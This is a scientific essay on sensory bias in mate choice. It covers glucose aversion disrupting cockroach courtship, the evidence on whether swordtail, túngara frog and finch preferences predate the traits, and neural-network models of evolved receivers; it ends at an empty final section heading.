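When a male meets a receptive female, he turns his back to her and raises his wings, exposing glands that secrete a mixture of sugars, fats and amino acids. She climbs onto his back to eat, which lets him reach back under her with his abdomen and grasp her genitalia. He needs only a few seconds, but if she climbs down before he has hold of her, the attempt fails.

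In *Nutritional condition affects tergal gland secretion and courtship success of male cockroaches* (2022), McPherson, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues tested how much the meal of gland secretion matters for mating by gluing over the main gland openings of 20 males. Only 10 per cent of these males mated, while every male in two control groups did, including males with glue beside the glands.

The meal does females very little good. A male's glands hold well under a microlitre of secretion, and their narrow openings make it hard to reach. The same team gave starving females two new males every day, clipped so that they could not mate. Females lived 15.0 days with males whose glands were intact and 13.2 days with males whose glands had been glued, not a significant difference (*p* = 0.084). Even if the difference was real, it required a daily supply of new males.

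A female may still learn something about a male from his secretion. Males that had eaten normally for a week mated 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 48.3 per cent for males that had eaten nothing, and females fed for longer on the secretion of the fed males. But a week without food is extreme, and diluting the males' food made no significant difference.

Males of other species also use food to attract or hold a mate. A female decorated cricket eats a jelly-like gift from the male while sperm drains into her from a capsule attached to her body, and then she eats the capsule. *Sexually antagonistic coevolution of the male nuptial gift and female feeding behaviour* explains that the longer the gift delays her, the more sperm she receives, up to about 50 minutes. Males of the spider *Pisaura mirabilis* offer prey wrapped in silk, and *Male Investment in Nuptial Gifts in Pisaura mirabilis*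 reports that hungrier females are more willing to mate. Some males wrap empty insect skins or bits of plant instead, though *Plasticity of vibratory courtship in response to nuptial gift quality* describes this as uncommon and unstable.

It can be hard to tell whether such a gift manipulates the female or simply feeds her. *Mating competition among females* found that female bushcrickets that ate the male's gift waited longer before mating again, which looks like manipulation. In an earlier study, however, females kept from eating the gift remated sooner only when food was short, perhaps because they were looking for another meal.

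### How glucose came to taste bitter

In the mid-1980s, pest controllers began to rely on baits that mixed insecticide with sugars such as glucose and fructose. By 1989, a population of German cockroaches in Florida would not eat them. These cockroaches were avoiding the glucose and had no special resistance to the insecticide.

*Glucose aversion* (Wada-Katsumata and Schal, 2024) reports that the trait is inherited and that a single major gene appears to control it. One copy of the gene variant is enough to make a cockroach avoid glucose, and two copies make the aversion about ten times stronger. Injecting glucose into the body changed neither type's feeding preferences, so the aversion depends on the taste of glucose and not on its effects after a meal.

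In *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013) recorded from the taste hairs on the cockroaches' mouthparts, each of which contains several neurons. In ordinary cockroaches, glucose and fructose both stimulate a "sweet" neuron, while caffeine stimulates a "bitter" one. In glucose-averse cockroaches, glucose also stimulates the bitter neuron and weakens the response of the sweet one. Responses to fructose and caffeine are much the same in both groups.

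A glucose-averse cockroach still eats sweet things and rejects bitter ones, but glucose now tastes bitter to it. Its inner objective could therefore be the same as its ancestors', with only the sensory input changed.

The team also found glucose-averse cockroaches in seven of 19 populations collected in 2009 and 2010. They made up 0.5 per cent of a Moscow population and 30 per cent of one from Puerto Rico. Nobody knows where the trait came from. It may be an old, rare variant that once protected cockroaches from plant toxins containing glucose. If so, the baits would have spread the aversion without the need for a new mutation.

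### Females that stop eating too soon

In *Rapid evolution of an adaptive taste polymorphism disrupts courtship behavior* (2022), Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and colleagues compared a laboratory strain collected in 1947, before the baits were in use, with a strain descended from the averse Florida population. They filmed one male and one female together for 24 hours. The table gives the average length of a feeding bout, first in failed courtships and then just before copulation.

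| Male | Female | Pairs that mated | Feeding, failed courtship | Feeding, successful courtship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 43 of 52 (83%) | 4.6 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Averse | Ordinary | 40 of 52 (77%) | 4.2 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Ordinary | Averse | 34 of 67 (51%) | 2.8 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Averse | Averse | 50 of 80 (63%) | 3.6 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

Averse females fed more briefly than ordinary females whichever male they were with, and mated least often with ordinary males. Those that did mate with an ordinary male climbed on to feed an average of 2.7 times first, so a male could still succeed if the female kept coming back.

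The puzzle was that the secretion contains little glucose. Its main sugars include maltose and maltotriose, chains of two and three glucose units that taste sweet to averse cockroaches. But Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2021), in *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach*, had found that enzymes in cockroach saliva split these chains into glucose. An averse cockroach that starts drinking a maltose solution stops within seconds.

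The same thing seems to happen in courtship. Averse females accepted fresh secretion from ordinary males about as readily as ordinary females did, but drank only about a quarter as much in one bout. After the secretion had been mixed with an averse female's saliva for five minutes, only 27 per cent of averse females started drinking it, compared with 85 per cent of ordinary females. Adding acarbose, a drug that blocks the enzymes, raised acceptance among averse females back to 90 per cent.

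The timing doesn't quite fit, though. In the test tube, saliva took between five and ten seconds to raise glucose significantly, but averse females usually stop feeding before four seconds. Saliva may work faster on the mouthparts, or the glucose already in the secretion may matter more than the team supposes. The secretion contains 4.7 millimoles of glucose per litre, and half of averse females refuse plain glucose at 2.2. The team argues that the other ingredients mask this much glucose, since females do start eating. Putting acarbose into the glands of live males would show how much of the problem is due to saliva.

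Another experiment gives better evidence that taste causes the failed matings. The researchers added fructose, which averse cockroaches still like, to the glands of ordinary males. Averse females then fed for 7.8 seconds before copulation instead of 3.0, and 12 of 20 pairs mated. Only three of 20 pairs mated when the males were untreated, and four of 25 when the males had only the blue dye used to colour the fructose. The males' looks, smell and behaviour were presumably much the same in all three groups.

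The team also checked whether the aversion was responsible, rather than another difference between two strains that had lived apart for decades. They crossed the strains, let the descendants interbreed for eight generations, and sorted them by their response to glucose. With ordinary males, all 15 females from the glucose-accepting line mated, after feeding for an average of 6.3 seconds. Of the 20 females with two copies of the aversion variant, 12 mated, after feeding for an average of 4.1 seconds. Among females with one copy, those less sensitive to glucose fed for 5.8 seconds and those more sensitive fed for 3.8. Shorter feeding is therefore associated with the aversion, although a neighbouring gene could contribute.

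### What changed in the males

Averse females seem to do better with averse males. When Wada-Katsumata and colleagues gave 27 averse females a choice between one male of each strain, 12 mated with the averse male, four with the ordinary male and 11 with neither. The preference was only just significant (*p* = 0.046), and the success rates of the two kinds of male in the table, 63 and 51 per cent, do not differ significantly. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports an earlier experiment in which averse females mated equally with both kinds of male. The averse males' advantage is therefore less certain than the averse females' difficulty in mating.

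Wada-Katsumata, Hatano and Schal (2023) reported in *Gustatory polymorphism mediates a new adaptive courtship strategy* that averse males' secretion had a fifth as much glucose as that of ordinary males, somewhat less maltose, and two and a half times as much maltotriose. Saliva breaks down maltotriose more slowly than maltose. When the researchers mixed averse males' secretion with saliva, glucose had not risen significantly after ten seconds. Averse females also ate more of this secretion in one bout than of ordinary males' secretion.

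Averse males also seemed to begin copulating sooner with averse females, an average of 2.2 seconds after feeding started, compared with 3.3 seconds for ordinary males. This would help a male whose partner is about to leave, but the difference was not significant in the 2022 analysis. Averse males also took 3.3 seconds with ordinary females, so they aren't faster with every partner. The change in the secretion has stronger support than the change in speed.

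Males from the averse and accepting crossbred lines did not differ in their sugars, their speed or their success with averse females. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the aversion gene also alters the male's glands or behaviour. Wada-Katsumata and colleagues conclude that the male traits evolved separately, because averse females favoured males that had them.

That is plausible, but the crossbreeding shows only that the traits can be inherited separately, not why they arose. The comparison is between one ordinary strain and one averse strain, caught 42 years apart, which could differ for many reasons, including chance. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*, a review, nevertheless treats the new sugar blend as an adjustment caused by the females' aversion. A stronger test would start several colonies from the same stock, expose half of them to glucose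 bait, and check whether the males' secretion changes in the same direction each time.

Another reason for caution is that ordinary females also responded to the averse males' secretion at lower concentrations than to that of ordinary males. If males can make a secretion that both kinds of female find tastier, it is unclear why they hadn't done so already. Maltotriose may take a lot of resources to produce, or ordinary females may feed for long enough that a tastier secretion would win a male few extra matings.

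### Selection on feeding reaches mating

Sugar baits killed cockroaches that ate glucose, so aversion to glucose spread. Females use the same mouthparts to taste food and the secretion males offer during courtship, so the females that survived were also quicker to abandon a courting male. The secretion had worked on their ancestors but now often failed, which gave males with less glucose in theirs a chance to do better. The change in females is a correlated response to selection on feeding. When researchers bred guppies for their response to coloured food, female mate preference shifted only weakly, but in cockroaches the effect is large and its route through the taste neurons is fairly clear.

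The females' saliva may be changing too. Wada-Katsumata and Schal measured lower salivary enzyme activity in averse females than in ordinary females, which had the highest of any group. Lower activity would release less glucose from a male's secretion and let a female feed for longer. It would also let her eat more of other sugary foods, so mating may not be the reason for the change.

The averse female gains nothing by resisting the male's lure, unlike goodeid females, which may have escaped exploitation when they stopped biting tail bands. In the choice tests, females that mated had about 40 young whichever kind of male they chose, so there is no sign that ordinary males made worse fathers. Being lured had helped her to mate, and she lost some of that help because of a change that was useful only at the bait.

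Without bait, the aversion to glucose is a handicap. Wada-Katsumata and colleagues describe populations that began with equal numbers of ordinary and glucose-averse cockroaches. Over 12 months the ordinary cockroaches became noticeably more common, even on food without added glucose, and the review attributes this partly to mating. The aversion may therefore persist only where people keep putting out glucose bait.

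Wada-Katsumata and Schal point out that nobody knows whether the mating problems occur outside the laboratory. If they do, they are probably worst for females where aversion is rare, because most of the males they meet will be ordinary. Males in such a population would gain little from a new secretion, since most females would still like the old one. Selection on males would be strong only once aversion became common. A response in males is most likely to be found in the laboratory strain, where every female is averse after about 150 generations, but aversion may never become that common in wild populations.

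### Did the secretion begin as a trap?

Wada-Katsumata and colleagues think males probably evolved the secretion by exploiting the appetite of females, who are hungry at that time because their eggs are developing. The meal is tiny and hard to reach, and a change in the taste of food disrupted courtship, which both fit this idea. But these observations only show how the secretion works now. It could have begun as a nourishing gift and shrunk until little but the taste was left, and males of some other cockroach species do give females useful amounts of nitrogen.

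"Trap" is also a slightly awkward word for it, because the cockroach's secretion really is sugar, though only a small amount, whereas a characin's flag only looks like an ant.

The female's response may not be a plain food preference. Wada-Katsumata, Ozaki and colleagues (2009), in *Behavioral and electrophysiological studies on the sexually biased synergism*, found that a fatty compound in the secretion strengthens females' taste response to maltotriose, and that this effect differs between the sexes. Females may have evolved a special liking for the mixture after males began to offer it, or they may simply need more fat and sugar than males do because they produce eggs. Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing females of related species whose males lack these glands. If those females also respond more strongly than males to the mixture, females probably liked it before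 males began to offer it.

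## Swordtails, túngara frogs and finches: did the preference come before the trait?

Biologists have studied swordtail fish, túngara frogs and estrildid finches by testing females whose own males lack a trait, as researchers could do with cockroaches.

### What the comparison needs

Suppose that males of species A have an ornament, males of its closest relative B don't, and females of both species prefer it. In the simplest history, the preference evolved once, in the common ancestor of A and B, and the ornament evolved later in A. But perhaps the common ancestor had both, and B's males lost the ornament. A more distant relative, C, can help decide between these histories. If C's males also lack the ornament and its females prefer it, the preference probably came first.

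Basolo (1996), in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, listed three things that a researcher has to show:

1. Females prefer the trait in males of their own species.
2. The ancestors of the group lacked the trait.
3. Females also prefer the trait in a species whose males lack it, and whose ancestors generally lacked it too.

Meeting these three criteria establishes that a preference is older than a trait, but the preference could still arise anywhere between the eye and the parts of the brain that make decisions. Basolo added a fourth criterion for calling it a sensory bias: the researcher must find a bias in a particular sense, such as hearing, that predicts which males the females will prefer.

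### Artificial swords

A swordtail's sword consists of long rays at the bottom of the tail fin, with black stripes along the edges and a yellow, orange or green band between them. Female green swordtails (*Xiphophorus helleri*) prefer males with longer swords. Platyfish, which belong to the same genus, have no swords, and neither do the five species of *Priapella*, a closely related genus.

Basolo gave females of these swordless fish a choice between two males of their own species, one with an artificial sword in the usual stripes and colour and one with a transparent attachment of the same length. Both males had therefore been through surgery and had to swim with an attachment. All six southern platyfish females preferred the male with the visible sword, as did all six variable platyfish females and 13 of 14 *Priapella olmecae* females. Six out of six is close to the weakest result that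 could count as evidence, since six females choosing at random would all pick the same kind of male about 3 per cent of the time.

In another test, 12 *Priapella* females each met one male, and those that met males with longer swords spent more time in courtship (*r* = 0.9). So these females respond to the length of an ornament that no male of their species has.

### Where the platyfish belong

In 1994, Axel Meyer and colleagues built a family tree from parts of three genes, and it placed the platyfish among the swordtails rather than outside them. They concluded that the ancestor of the whole genus had a sword, which the platyfish later lost. Platyfish females could then have inherited their preference from a time when males had swords, so it would not show whether the preference evolved before the sword.

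Basolo objected that Meyer's team had counted short, colourless points on the tails of some platyfish as swords. Even on Meyer's tree, several components of a complete sword seemed to have evolved later, within the genus. The preference of female *Priapella* for swords was a better reply, because it is hard to explain as a leftover from ancestors with swords. Every proposed tree puts *Priapella* outside the swordtail genus, and no fish in the family outside that genus is known to have a complete sword.

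Later genetic work has mostly supported Meyer on the platyfish. Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013), in *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, concluded that the genus's ancestor had a sword, but accepted that the *Priapella* result tends to support the idea that the preference came first. Du, Ricci and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogenomic analyses of all species of swordtail fishes (genus Xiphophorus)*, used whole genomes from all 26 described species and also concluded that platyfish had lost the sword while females kept the preference. They called this pattern "not compatible" with a pre-existing bias.

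That goes too far. Their argument removes the platyfish as evidence that the preference came first, but it doesn't address *Priapella*.

The new tree also does not quite prove that the ancestors of platyfish had swords. It groups platyfish with the northern swordtails and leaves the southern swordtails outside. The sword could have evolved once and then been lost in platyfish, or it could have evolved separately in the northern and southern swordtails. Either history takes two evolutionary changes. Northern and southern swords do differ in how their rays branch and how the upper stripe develops. Kang and colleagues' statistical reconstruction strongly favoured an ancestor with a sword, but their simpler counts of evolutionary changes gave inconsistent answers.

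If platyfish did lose the sword, they are good evidence that the preference is stable. The genus began to diversify roughly 5 million years ago, so the preference may have lasted for much of that time without any swords to trigger it. That would be surprising if the preference went unused, since nothing would stop it from drifting. But perhaps females were using it all along to choose males by something other than a sword.

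### A taste for swords or for length?

A female who picks a male with a sword over an otherwise identical male might like swords, long fish or large males. All three preferences predict the same choice, so an experimenter has to find a pair of males for which they predict different choices.

Rosenthal and Evans (1998), in *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri reflects a bias*, tested the preference by changing the size of images. Female green swordtails preferred a male with a sword to the same male without one, but the preference disappeared when the researchers enlarged the swordless male to make up for the lost length. A preference for the sword itself should have persisted. A sword shown alone attracted females no more than an empty background did.

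Rosenthal and Evans interpreted this as a general preference for large males. But a preference for length explains the result slightly better than a preference for bulk. Enlarging the swordless male made his whole body bigger, so a female who cared only about bulk should then have preferred him.

In reply to Rosenthal and Evans, Basolo (1998) compared green swordtails with *Priapella* in *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*. Green swordtail females responded about as strongly to body size as to sword length, which fits Rosenthal and Evans's explanation. *Priapella* females preferred longer swords but showed no preference for larger bodies. An ancestral preference for large males therefore can't fully explain the preference for swords, at least in *Priapella*.

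The preference for swords was also stronger in *Priapella* than in the green swordtails. If ornament and preference had exaggerated each other, as in Fisherian runaway, we would expect the opposite. The preference has therefore changed since the two lineages split. It may have weakened where males had swords because acting on it harmed females, or it may have strengthened in *Priapella* for some unrelated reason.

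*Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (Ord, 2026) nevertheless treats the bias as a preference for larger mates. On this view, a sword makes a male look bigger and takes fewer resources than growing a larger body. Male sailfin mollies, which belong to the same family, achieve a similar effect with a tall fin on the back, and male mosquitofish with a large gonopodium, the fin that transfers sperm. The explanation is attractive for the family as a whole but fits *Priapella* poorly.

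Trainor and Basolo (2005) found that female green swordtails prefer incomplete swords with full black stripes to incomplete swords with no black. This suggests a preference for something besides length, although the stripes may just make length easier to judge. In *The perceptual effects of signal components*, Caves and Kelley (2025) tested 24 females with pairs of animated males that differed in size. When the swords had black edges, females preferred the larger male, and more strongly as the size difference grew. Without the edges, they showed no clear preference for size, though they spent as much time near the males as before. But the trials without edges all came at least five months later, so age or familiarity may explain part of the change.

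Whether a female prefers swords or length in general determines which male traits can exploit her preference. If she likes only swords, males have to evolve swords, but if she likes length, a longer body or some other extension of the tail could work too, and males will tend to evolve whichever is easiest. A researcher who has tested only one stimulus can't tell how many others would have the same effect.

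### Females that dislike swords

*Evaluation and hedonic value in mate choice* (Rosenthal 2018) reports that the preference for swords has weakened, disappeared or reversed in different lineages of the swordtail genus. In *Xiphophorus birchmanni*, a northern swordtail, males have almost entirely lost the sword, and females prefer males without one. The females still prefer large males, but *Multivariate male traits misalign with multivariate female preferences in the swordtail fish* (Fisher, Mascuch and Rosenthal 2009) found that they also prefer small dorsal fins, even though the largest males tend to have the largest fins. Whatever the ancestral rule was, these females now judge a male's size separately from the ornaments that make him look bigger.

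This is useful evidence of modularity because male traits alone wouldn't reveal it. *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* shows that swords and body size have tended to evolve together across the genus, which could happen whether females had a single preference for size or separate preferences for size and swords.

The bias can also change in only one sex. Basolo and Delaney (2001), in *Male biases for male characteristics in females*, found that male *Priapella* favour females with added swords, but male green swordtails reject them. Where only males have swords, a male attracted to swords would waste time courting other males, so selection could have reversed his response without changing the female's.

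*Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish* (Basolo, 2002) found that females of *Heterandria bimaculata*, a species outside the swordtail genus, prefer males without swords. This result weakens the *Priapella* argument, because Kang and colleagues consider *Heterandria* and *Priapella* the two genera most closely related to the swordtails. But Ord describes another experiment in which female sailfin and Tamesi mollies preferred videos of males with digitally added swords.

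| Fish | Do males have swords? | Females' response to swords |
|---|---|---|
| Green swordtail | Yes | Prefer them |
| Southern and variable platyfish | No | Prefer them |
| *Xiphophorus birchmanni* | Almost entirely lost | Dislike them |
| *Priapella olmecae* | No | Prefer them, more strongly than green swordtails do |
| *Heterandria bimaculata* | No | Dislike them |
| Sailfin and Tamesi mollies | No | Prefer them |

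The most plausible history is still that the preference is old and *Heterandria* lost it, since fish on several branches share the preference. But the evidence is less clear than it was when *Priapella* was the only close relative anyone had tested.

*Heterandria* is also a reminder that biologists mostly study the biases that led to ornaments. If a male with a slightly longer tail appears in a species whose females dislike long tails, he leaves few young, the trait disappears, and nobody looks for the bias that stopped it. Existing biases may discourage new ornaments about as often as they favour them.

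### The whine and the chuck

A male túngara frog's call begins with a whine, a tone that falls in pitch. He can then add one or more short, harsh sounds called chucks. A whine alone can attract a female, but according to Ryan in Nautilus, adding a chuck makes the call 500 per cent more attractive.

Ryan and Stanley Rand looked for the reason in the inner ear. In both the túngara frog and a related species, *Physalaemus coloradorum*, an organ called the basilar papilla is most sensitive to sounds of about 2,200 hertz. The túngara frog's chuck seems to suit this tuning. Male *P. coloradorum* make no sound at that frequency, but when Ryan and Rand added a chuck to synthetic versions of their calls, the females preferred it. The swordtail experiments lack comparable sensory measurements, and in 1996 Basolo knew of no case besides the túngara frog that met all four criteria.

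However, this evidence comes from only one relative without chucks. Santiago Ron re-examined the case in 2008 with more species. Mizuno and Soma (2022), in *Star finches Neochmia ruficauda have a visual preference for white dot patterns*, cite that work as a dissent from the view that such preferences come before the trait. A year later, *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* still described the preference for complex calls as common among the related frogs, whether or not their males make such calls.

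Testing more species can change the answer to whether the preference came before the trait. If the only relative of the túngara frog tested likes chucks, the simplest explanation is a shared ancestor that liked them. If several other relatives were indifferent, the preference might just as well have evolved along with the chuck in one lineage and separately in another. Knowing how the ear is tuned wouldn't settle this, because a female can hear a sound clearly without being attracted to it.

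The chuck raises the same problem as the sword. In 31 experiments, Ryan's team altered the call, for example by replacing the chuck with white noise, parts of other species' calls, or bells and whistles. Females found many of these sounds attractive. White noise contains all frequencies, including those near 2,200 hertz, so its appeal could still come from the tuning of the ear. But the range of attractive sounds suggests a broader rule, perhaps "prefer a whine with something added". The chuck may have spread because it was the first addition males happened to make. Researchers have also trained artificial neural networks on frog calls to study how unplanned preferences of this kind arise.

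Females may well benefit from this preference. They choose faster between a whine with a chuck and a plain whine than between two plain whines, which should leave them less exposed to predators. They also remember a call's location better when it has several chucks. Neither finding shows that they get better mates.

### White dots and hungry finches

About a quarter of the 134 species of estrildid finches, a family of small seed-eating birds, have white dots on their plumage, usually in both sexes. Their common ancestor probably had none. *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches* tests whether that ancestor already found dots interesting, perhaps because they look like seeds or termites.

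The researchers tested 95 birds of 12 species, some with dots and some without. They put paper with white dots in one cup and paper with white stripes in another, and counted how often each bird looked at each cup in an hour. When the birds were hungry, an estimated 61.5 per cent of their looks were at the dots (95 per cent confidence interval 50.7 to 70.3). When they had food, the figure was 56.1 per cent, not significantly different from chance. When the researchers excluded three species in which they had tested only one sex, the preference was significant in both conditions.

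Species with dotted plumage weren't significantly more attracted to dots than species without it, and males and females responded similarly. We would expect both results if the interest in dots came before the plumage. From the family tree, the researchers estimated a 62.2 per cent probability that the common ancestor preferred dots when hungry, and 52 per cent when fed. The first figure is modest support for an ancestral preference, but the second is close to even odds.

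The order of the tests weakens the evidence for a link with hunger. Every bird had its hungry test first and its fed test the next day, when it had already found that the dots weren't food and the patterns were no longer new. In Mizuno and Soma's earlier study of star finches, which used the same order, hungry birds pecked at dots more than at stripes, while fed birds hardly pecked at either but still looked at the dots more than at the stripes. Testing half the birds in the reverse order would show how much of the change was due to hunger.

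A more serious problem is that the birds may have learned the preference. They all ate seeds in captivity, which could have taught them to inspect small round things. A preference that 12 species each learned from similar food would look the same as one inherited from a common ancestor. Rodd and colleagues avoided this problem by raising their guppies on plain brown food. An equivalent test with finches would need chicks that had never eaten anything round.

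Looking at a piece of paper also differs from choosing a mate. Ryan describes a more direct test in the same family, in which experimenters attached upright feathers to the heads of males of two species. No species in the family has a crest, but females found the males with these "party hats" more attractive than ordinary ones. Since no male in the family could have attracted them with such a crest, the females' preference must be a by-product of something else, which this experiment alone does not identify.

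### Detecting and valuing

Many explanations of these preferences begin with the sense organs. For example, the frog's ear is tuned to a certain pitch, or a longer fish covers more of the female's retina. Rosenthal argues that this focus has led researchers to neglect evaluation, the process by which the brain makes a stimulus attractive, unattractive or uninteresting. *X. birchmanni* females can evidently see a sword, since they avoid males that have one.

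Rosenthal expresses the difference in a simple model:

preference = *g* × *f*(*s*)

Here *s* is the stimulus, *f*(*s*) is how strongly the senses respond to it, and *g* is the value the brain gives it, from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for strong attraction. If a sword produces a sensory response of 10 and *g* is 0.5, the preference is 5. If *g* changes to −0.5, the preference becomes −5, although the eye works as before. A more conspicuous sword would then make the male less attractive. The model is deliberately crude, since the same smell can be pleasant when faint and unpleasant when strong, but it shows why finding the same sensory response in two species doesn't establish that they share a preference.

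The European corn borer has two strains, and males of each are attracted to the scent of their own strain's females and repelled by the scent of the other's. Their antennae detect both scents in the same way, but neurons that connect to an "approach" region of the brain in one strain connect to an "avoid" region in the other. In silkmoths, disrupting a single gene can produce a similar switch.

In túngara frogs, the early stages of hearing respond to many kinds of call in both sexes. At a later stage, part of the midbrain responds only to the species' own calls in females, but to a wider range of calls in males. The ear helps explain why a chuck has such a strong effect, but the female's brain also determines in which calls it can have that effect.

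How much an animal values a trait can also change within its lifetime. Young female satin bowerbirds are startled by intense courtship displays, but older females prefer them. Some animals lose or reverse their preference for conspicuous mates after encountering signs of a predator.

This makes it easier for a borrowed preference to change without damaging the behaviour it came from. A guppy that became less sensitive to orange would have trouble finding orange fruit, but one whose brain gave less value to orange on males could still find fruit as well as before. The change would have to be specific to males, though. If a single response attracts guppies to orange wherever they see it, weakening that response would also reduce their interest in the fruit.

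Rosenthal suggests that abrupt reversals in preference may be common, because a small genetic change can redirect a signal in the brain. In many models of evolution, preferences instead shift gradually, and a strong attraction weakens before it becomes a dislike. When researchers bred male stalk-eyed flies for short eyestalks, females in those lines came to prefer short stalks, although females in the unselected lines preferred long ones.

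Rosenthal and Ryan (2022) likewise assign detection to the sense organs and evaluation to the brain, but the glucose-averse cockroach doesn't fit this division neatly. Glucose stimulates its bitter neuron, so the signal that reaches the brain already marks the food as something to reject. A change in a sense organ has therefore altered how the cockroach evaluates glucose, although Rosenthal attributes evaluation mostly to the brain.

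## Artificial neural networks selected for one task

Nobody can list every stimulus that would attract a female frog, or rerun her ancestry to see whether her preferences come out the same. *Beauty is in the efficient coding of the beholder* points out that researchers rarely assess how much perceptual biases matter in mate choice, because they don't know what most of the biases are. Such biases are much easier to study in simulated animals. An artificial neural network is a computer program made of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine how it responds to an input. Researchers can breed these networks for thousands of generations and measure their response to any stimulus. They also decide exactly what counts as success, so the outer selection is a known algorithm.

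### How to breed a receiver

Enquist and Arak (1993), in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, used neural networks selected for one task to argue that mechanisms for recognising signals have inevitable biases, which may be enough to explain exaggerated male ornaments. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes trying to repeat their study with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa.

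The simulated female has a retina of 36 cells in a square grid, ten hidden units and one output unit. The images are crude bird shapes made of black squares. A bird with a tail two squares long is a male of her own species, and a bird with a tail one square long belongs to another species. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(Σ*wᵢxᵢ* − *h*)))

Here *xᵢ* is an input, *wᵢ* is its weight, *h* is the unit's threshold and *a* sets how abruptly the unit switches on. If the output unit fires, the female accepts the male.

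Kamo started with 20 networks with random weights and repeated four steps for 10,000 generations:

1. Each network met 150 images: 50 males of its own species, 50 of the other species and 50 random patterns.
2. It gained a point for every male of its own species that it accepted, and lost a point for every other image that it accepted.
3. The ten networks with the highest scores left two copies each, and the other ten left none.
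4. Each weight in each copy had a one-in-ten chance of changing by a random amount.

Kamo then froze the weights and showed the networks new images, such as birds with longer tails. The networks had never been scored on these images, so any preference among them was a by-product.

Small choices in the scoring can have large effects. In one variation, Kamo showed each network 48 males of its own species, 16 of the other and 20 random patterns. Networks that accepted everything took over the population for a while before better ones replaced them. They spread because they earned 48 points and lost 36, which was better than refusing everything. Under the standard scheme, they would have earned 50 points and lost 100.

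### Do exaggerated tails get a stronger response?

Enquist and Arak's networks responded more strongly to a tail longer than the one they had been selected to accept. Ethologists call such an image a supernormal stimulus. In 1937, the psychologist Kenneth Spence suggested how learning to discriminate between stimuli could produce this effect. Learning to accept one stimulus creates an attraction that spreads to similar stimuli, and learning to reject another creates an aversion that spreads in the same way. The response to a new stimulus is the attraction minus the aversion. The invented numbers below show how the result depends on how far the attraction and the aversion each spread.

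| | Tail of one (reject) | Tail of two (accept) | Tail of three (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad spread | 6 − 10 = −4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Narrow spread | 4 − 10 = −6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

With a broad spread, the longest tail draws the strongest response because it is furthest from the tail to avoid. The review *Endless forms of sexual selection* still lists this "peak shift" among the possible origins of receiver bias.

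Kamo's networks did not show this effect. They accepted the correct tail 98.1 per cent of the time and the short tail 2.6 per cent. They often accepted a tail of three squares, but less often than the correct one. They accepted tails of intermediate length, made with grey squares, no more often. The 20 networks in a population are close relatives, so they are not 20 independent tests, but further populations gave the same result.

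Kamo called Enquist and Arak's result "completely wrong" and suspected that they had stopped training too early or selected too weakly, but Enquist and Arak had not described their procedure fully enough for anyone to check. Even if poor training produces the bias, the bias may still be common in nature, because animals don't learn from a fixed set of examples. When Kamo used new random patterns every generation, the networks still accepted about 60 per cent of them after 10,000 generations, along with about 20 per cent of the males of the wrong species. They also accepted every male of their own species, so no other image could have been accepted more often.

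It therefore seems too strong to call the preference for exaggeration "inevitable". But even Kamo's well-trained females were far more tolerant of a tail one square too long than of one a square too short. This tolerance would make long tails less of a handicap to males without pushing tails beyond two squares.

### Symmetry and the choice of rotations

In 1994, Enquist and Arak published another model, in which coloured patterns and the networks that had to recognise them evolved together. The patterns became bright and symmetrical. Enquist and Arak suggested that symmetry evolved because it made the patterns easier to recognise from different positions and angles.

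Bullock and Cliff (1996), in *Modelling Biases and Biasing Models*, ran the model 20 times and also got symmetrical patterns. They noticed that the program rotated patterns only by quarter turns. A pattern with four-fold symmetry looks the same after every quarter turn, so a network needs to recognise only one version of it. Real objects can turn to any angle. When Bullock and Cliff used 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, the patterns became much plainer and tended towards a single bold colour. Even initially symmetrical patterns lost their structure.

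The bright colours may also have been an artefact of the program. When a mutation would have pushed a colour beyond the permitted range, the program set it to the nearest extreme, which made extreme colours more common regardless of how the networks responded to them. Bullock and Cliff compare such results with Karl Sims's simulated creatures, some of which moved by hitting parts of their bodies together because the program failed to conserve momentum.

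Their networks still had biases, some of which depended on their random starting weights. For instance, a signal that began as solid green could evolve into solid blue because the network happened to be biased towards blue. The mistake was to treat the preference for complex symmetry as a general property of vision when it came from the way the program presented the patterns.

### Frog calls and the effects of history

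Results from a bird made of a few black squares can't be checked against a living animal. Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan avoided this problem by selecting networks to recognise the call of the túngara frog. In *Neural networks predict response biases of female túngara frogs* (1998), they compared the networks' responses to many novel calls with those of real females. Networks with several different architectures predicted the females' responses very accurately. Phelps and Ryan concluded that how strongly a female responds to a call may often be a by-product of selection for recognising her own species.

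This agreement doesn't show that the networks work like a frog's brain. Almost any system that recognises a call will probably respond more to similar calls than to very different ones, and that alone would produce some agreement.

In *History influences signal recognition* (2000), Phelps and Ryan gave networks different evolutionary histories before selecting them to recognise the túngara call. All the networks became equally good at recognising it, but they responded differently to novel calls. The networks whose history was closest to the one biologists infer for the túngara frog best predicted real females' responses. Similarity to the túngara call can't explain these differences, because every network was selected to recognise that same call.

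So a researcher who knew only how well these networks performed their task could not have predicted how they would respond outside it. The same may be true of two frog populations that recognise their own males equally well but have different ancestors. A new sound in male calls might succeed in one population and fail in the other.

Kamo found another by-product in networks that modelled hearing. Networks trained to accept tones with harmonics and reject noise came to favour consonant chords over dissonant ones, although their training had included no chords. When Kamo instead trained networks on the preference directly, by having them accept one consonant chord and reject one dissonant chord, the preference was narrower and did not extend to other chords.

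### Red food, red mates and blue mates

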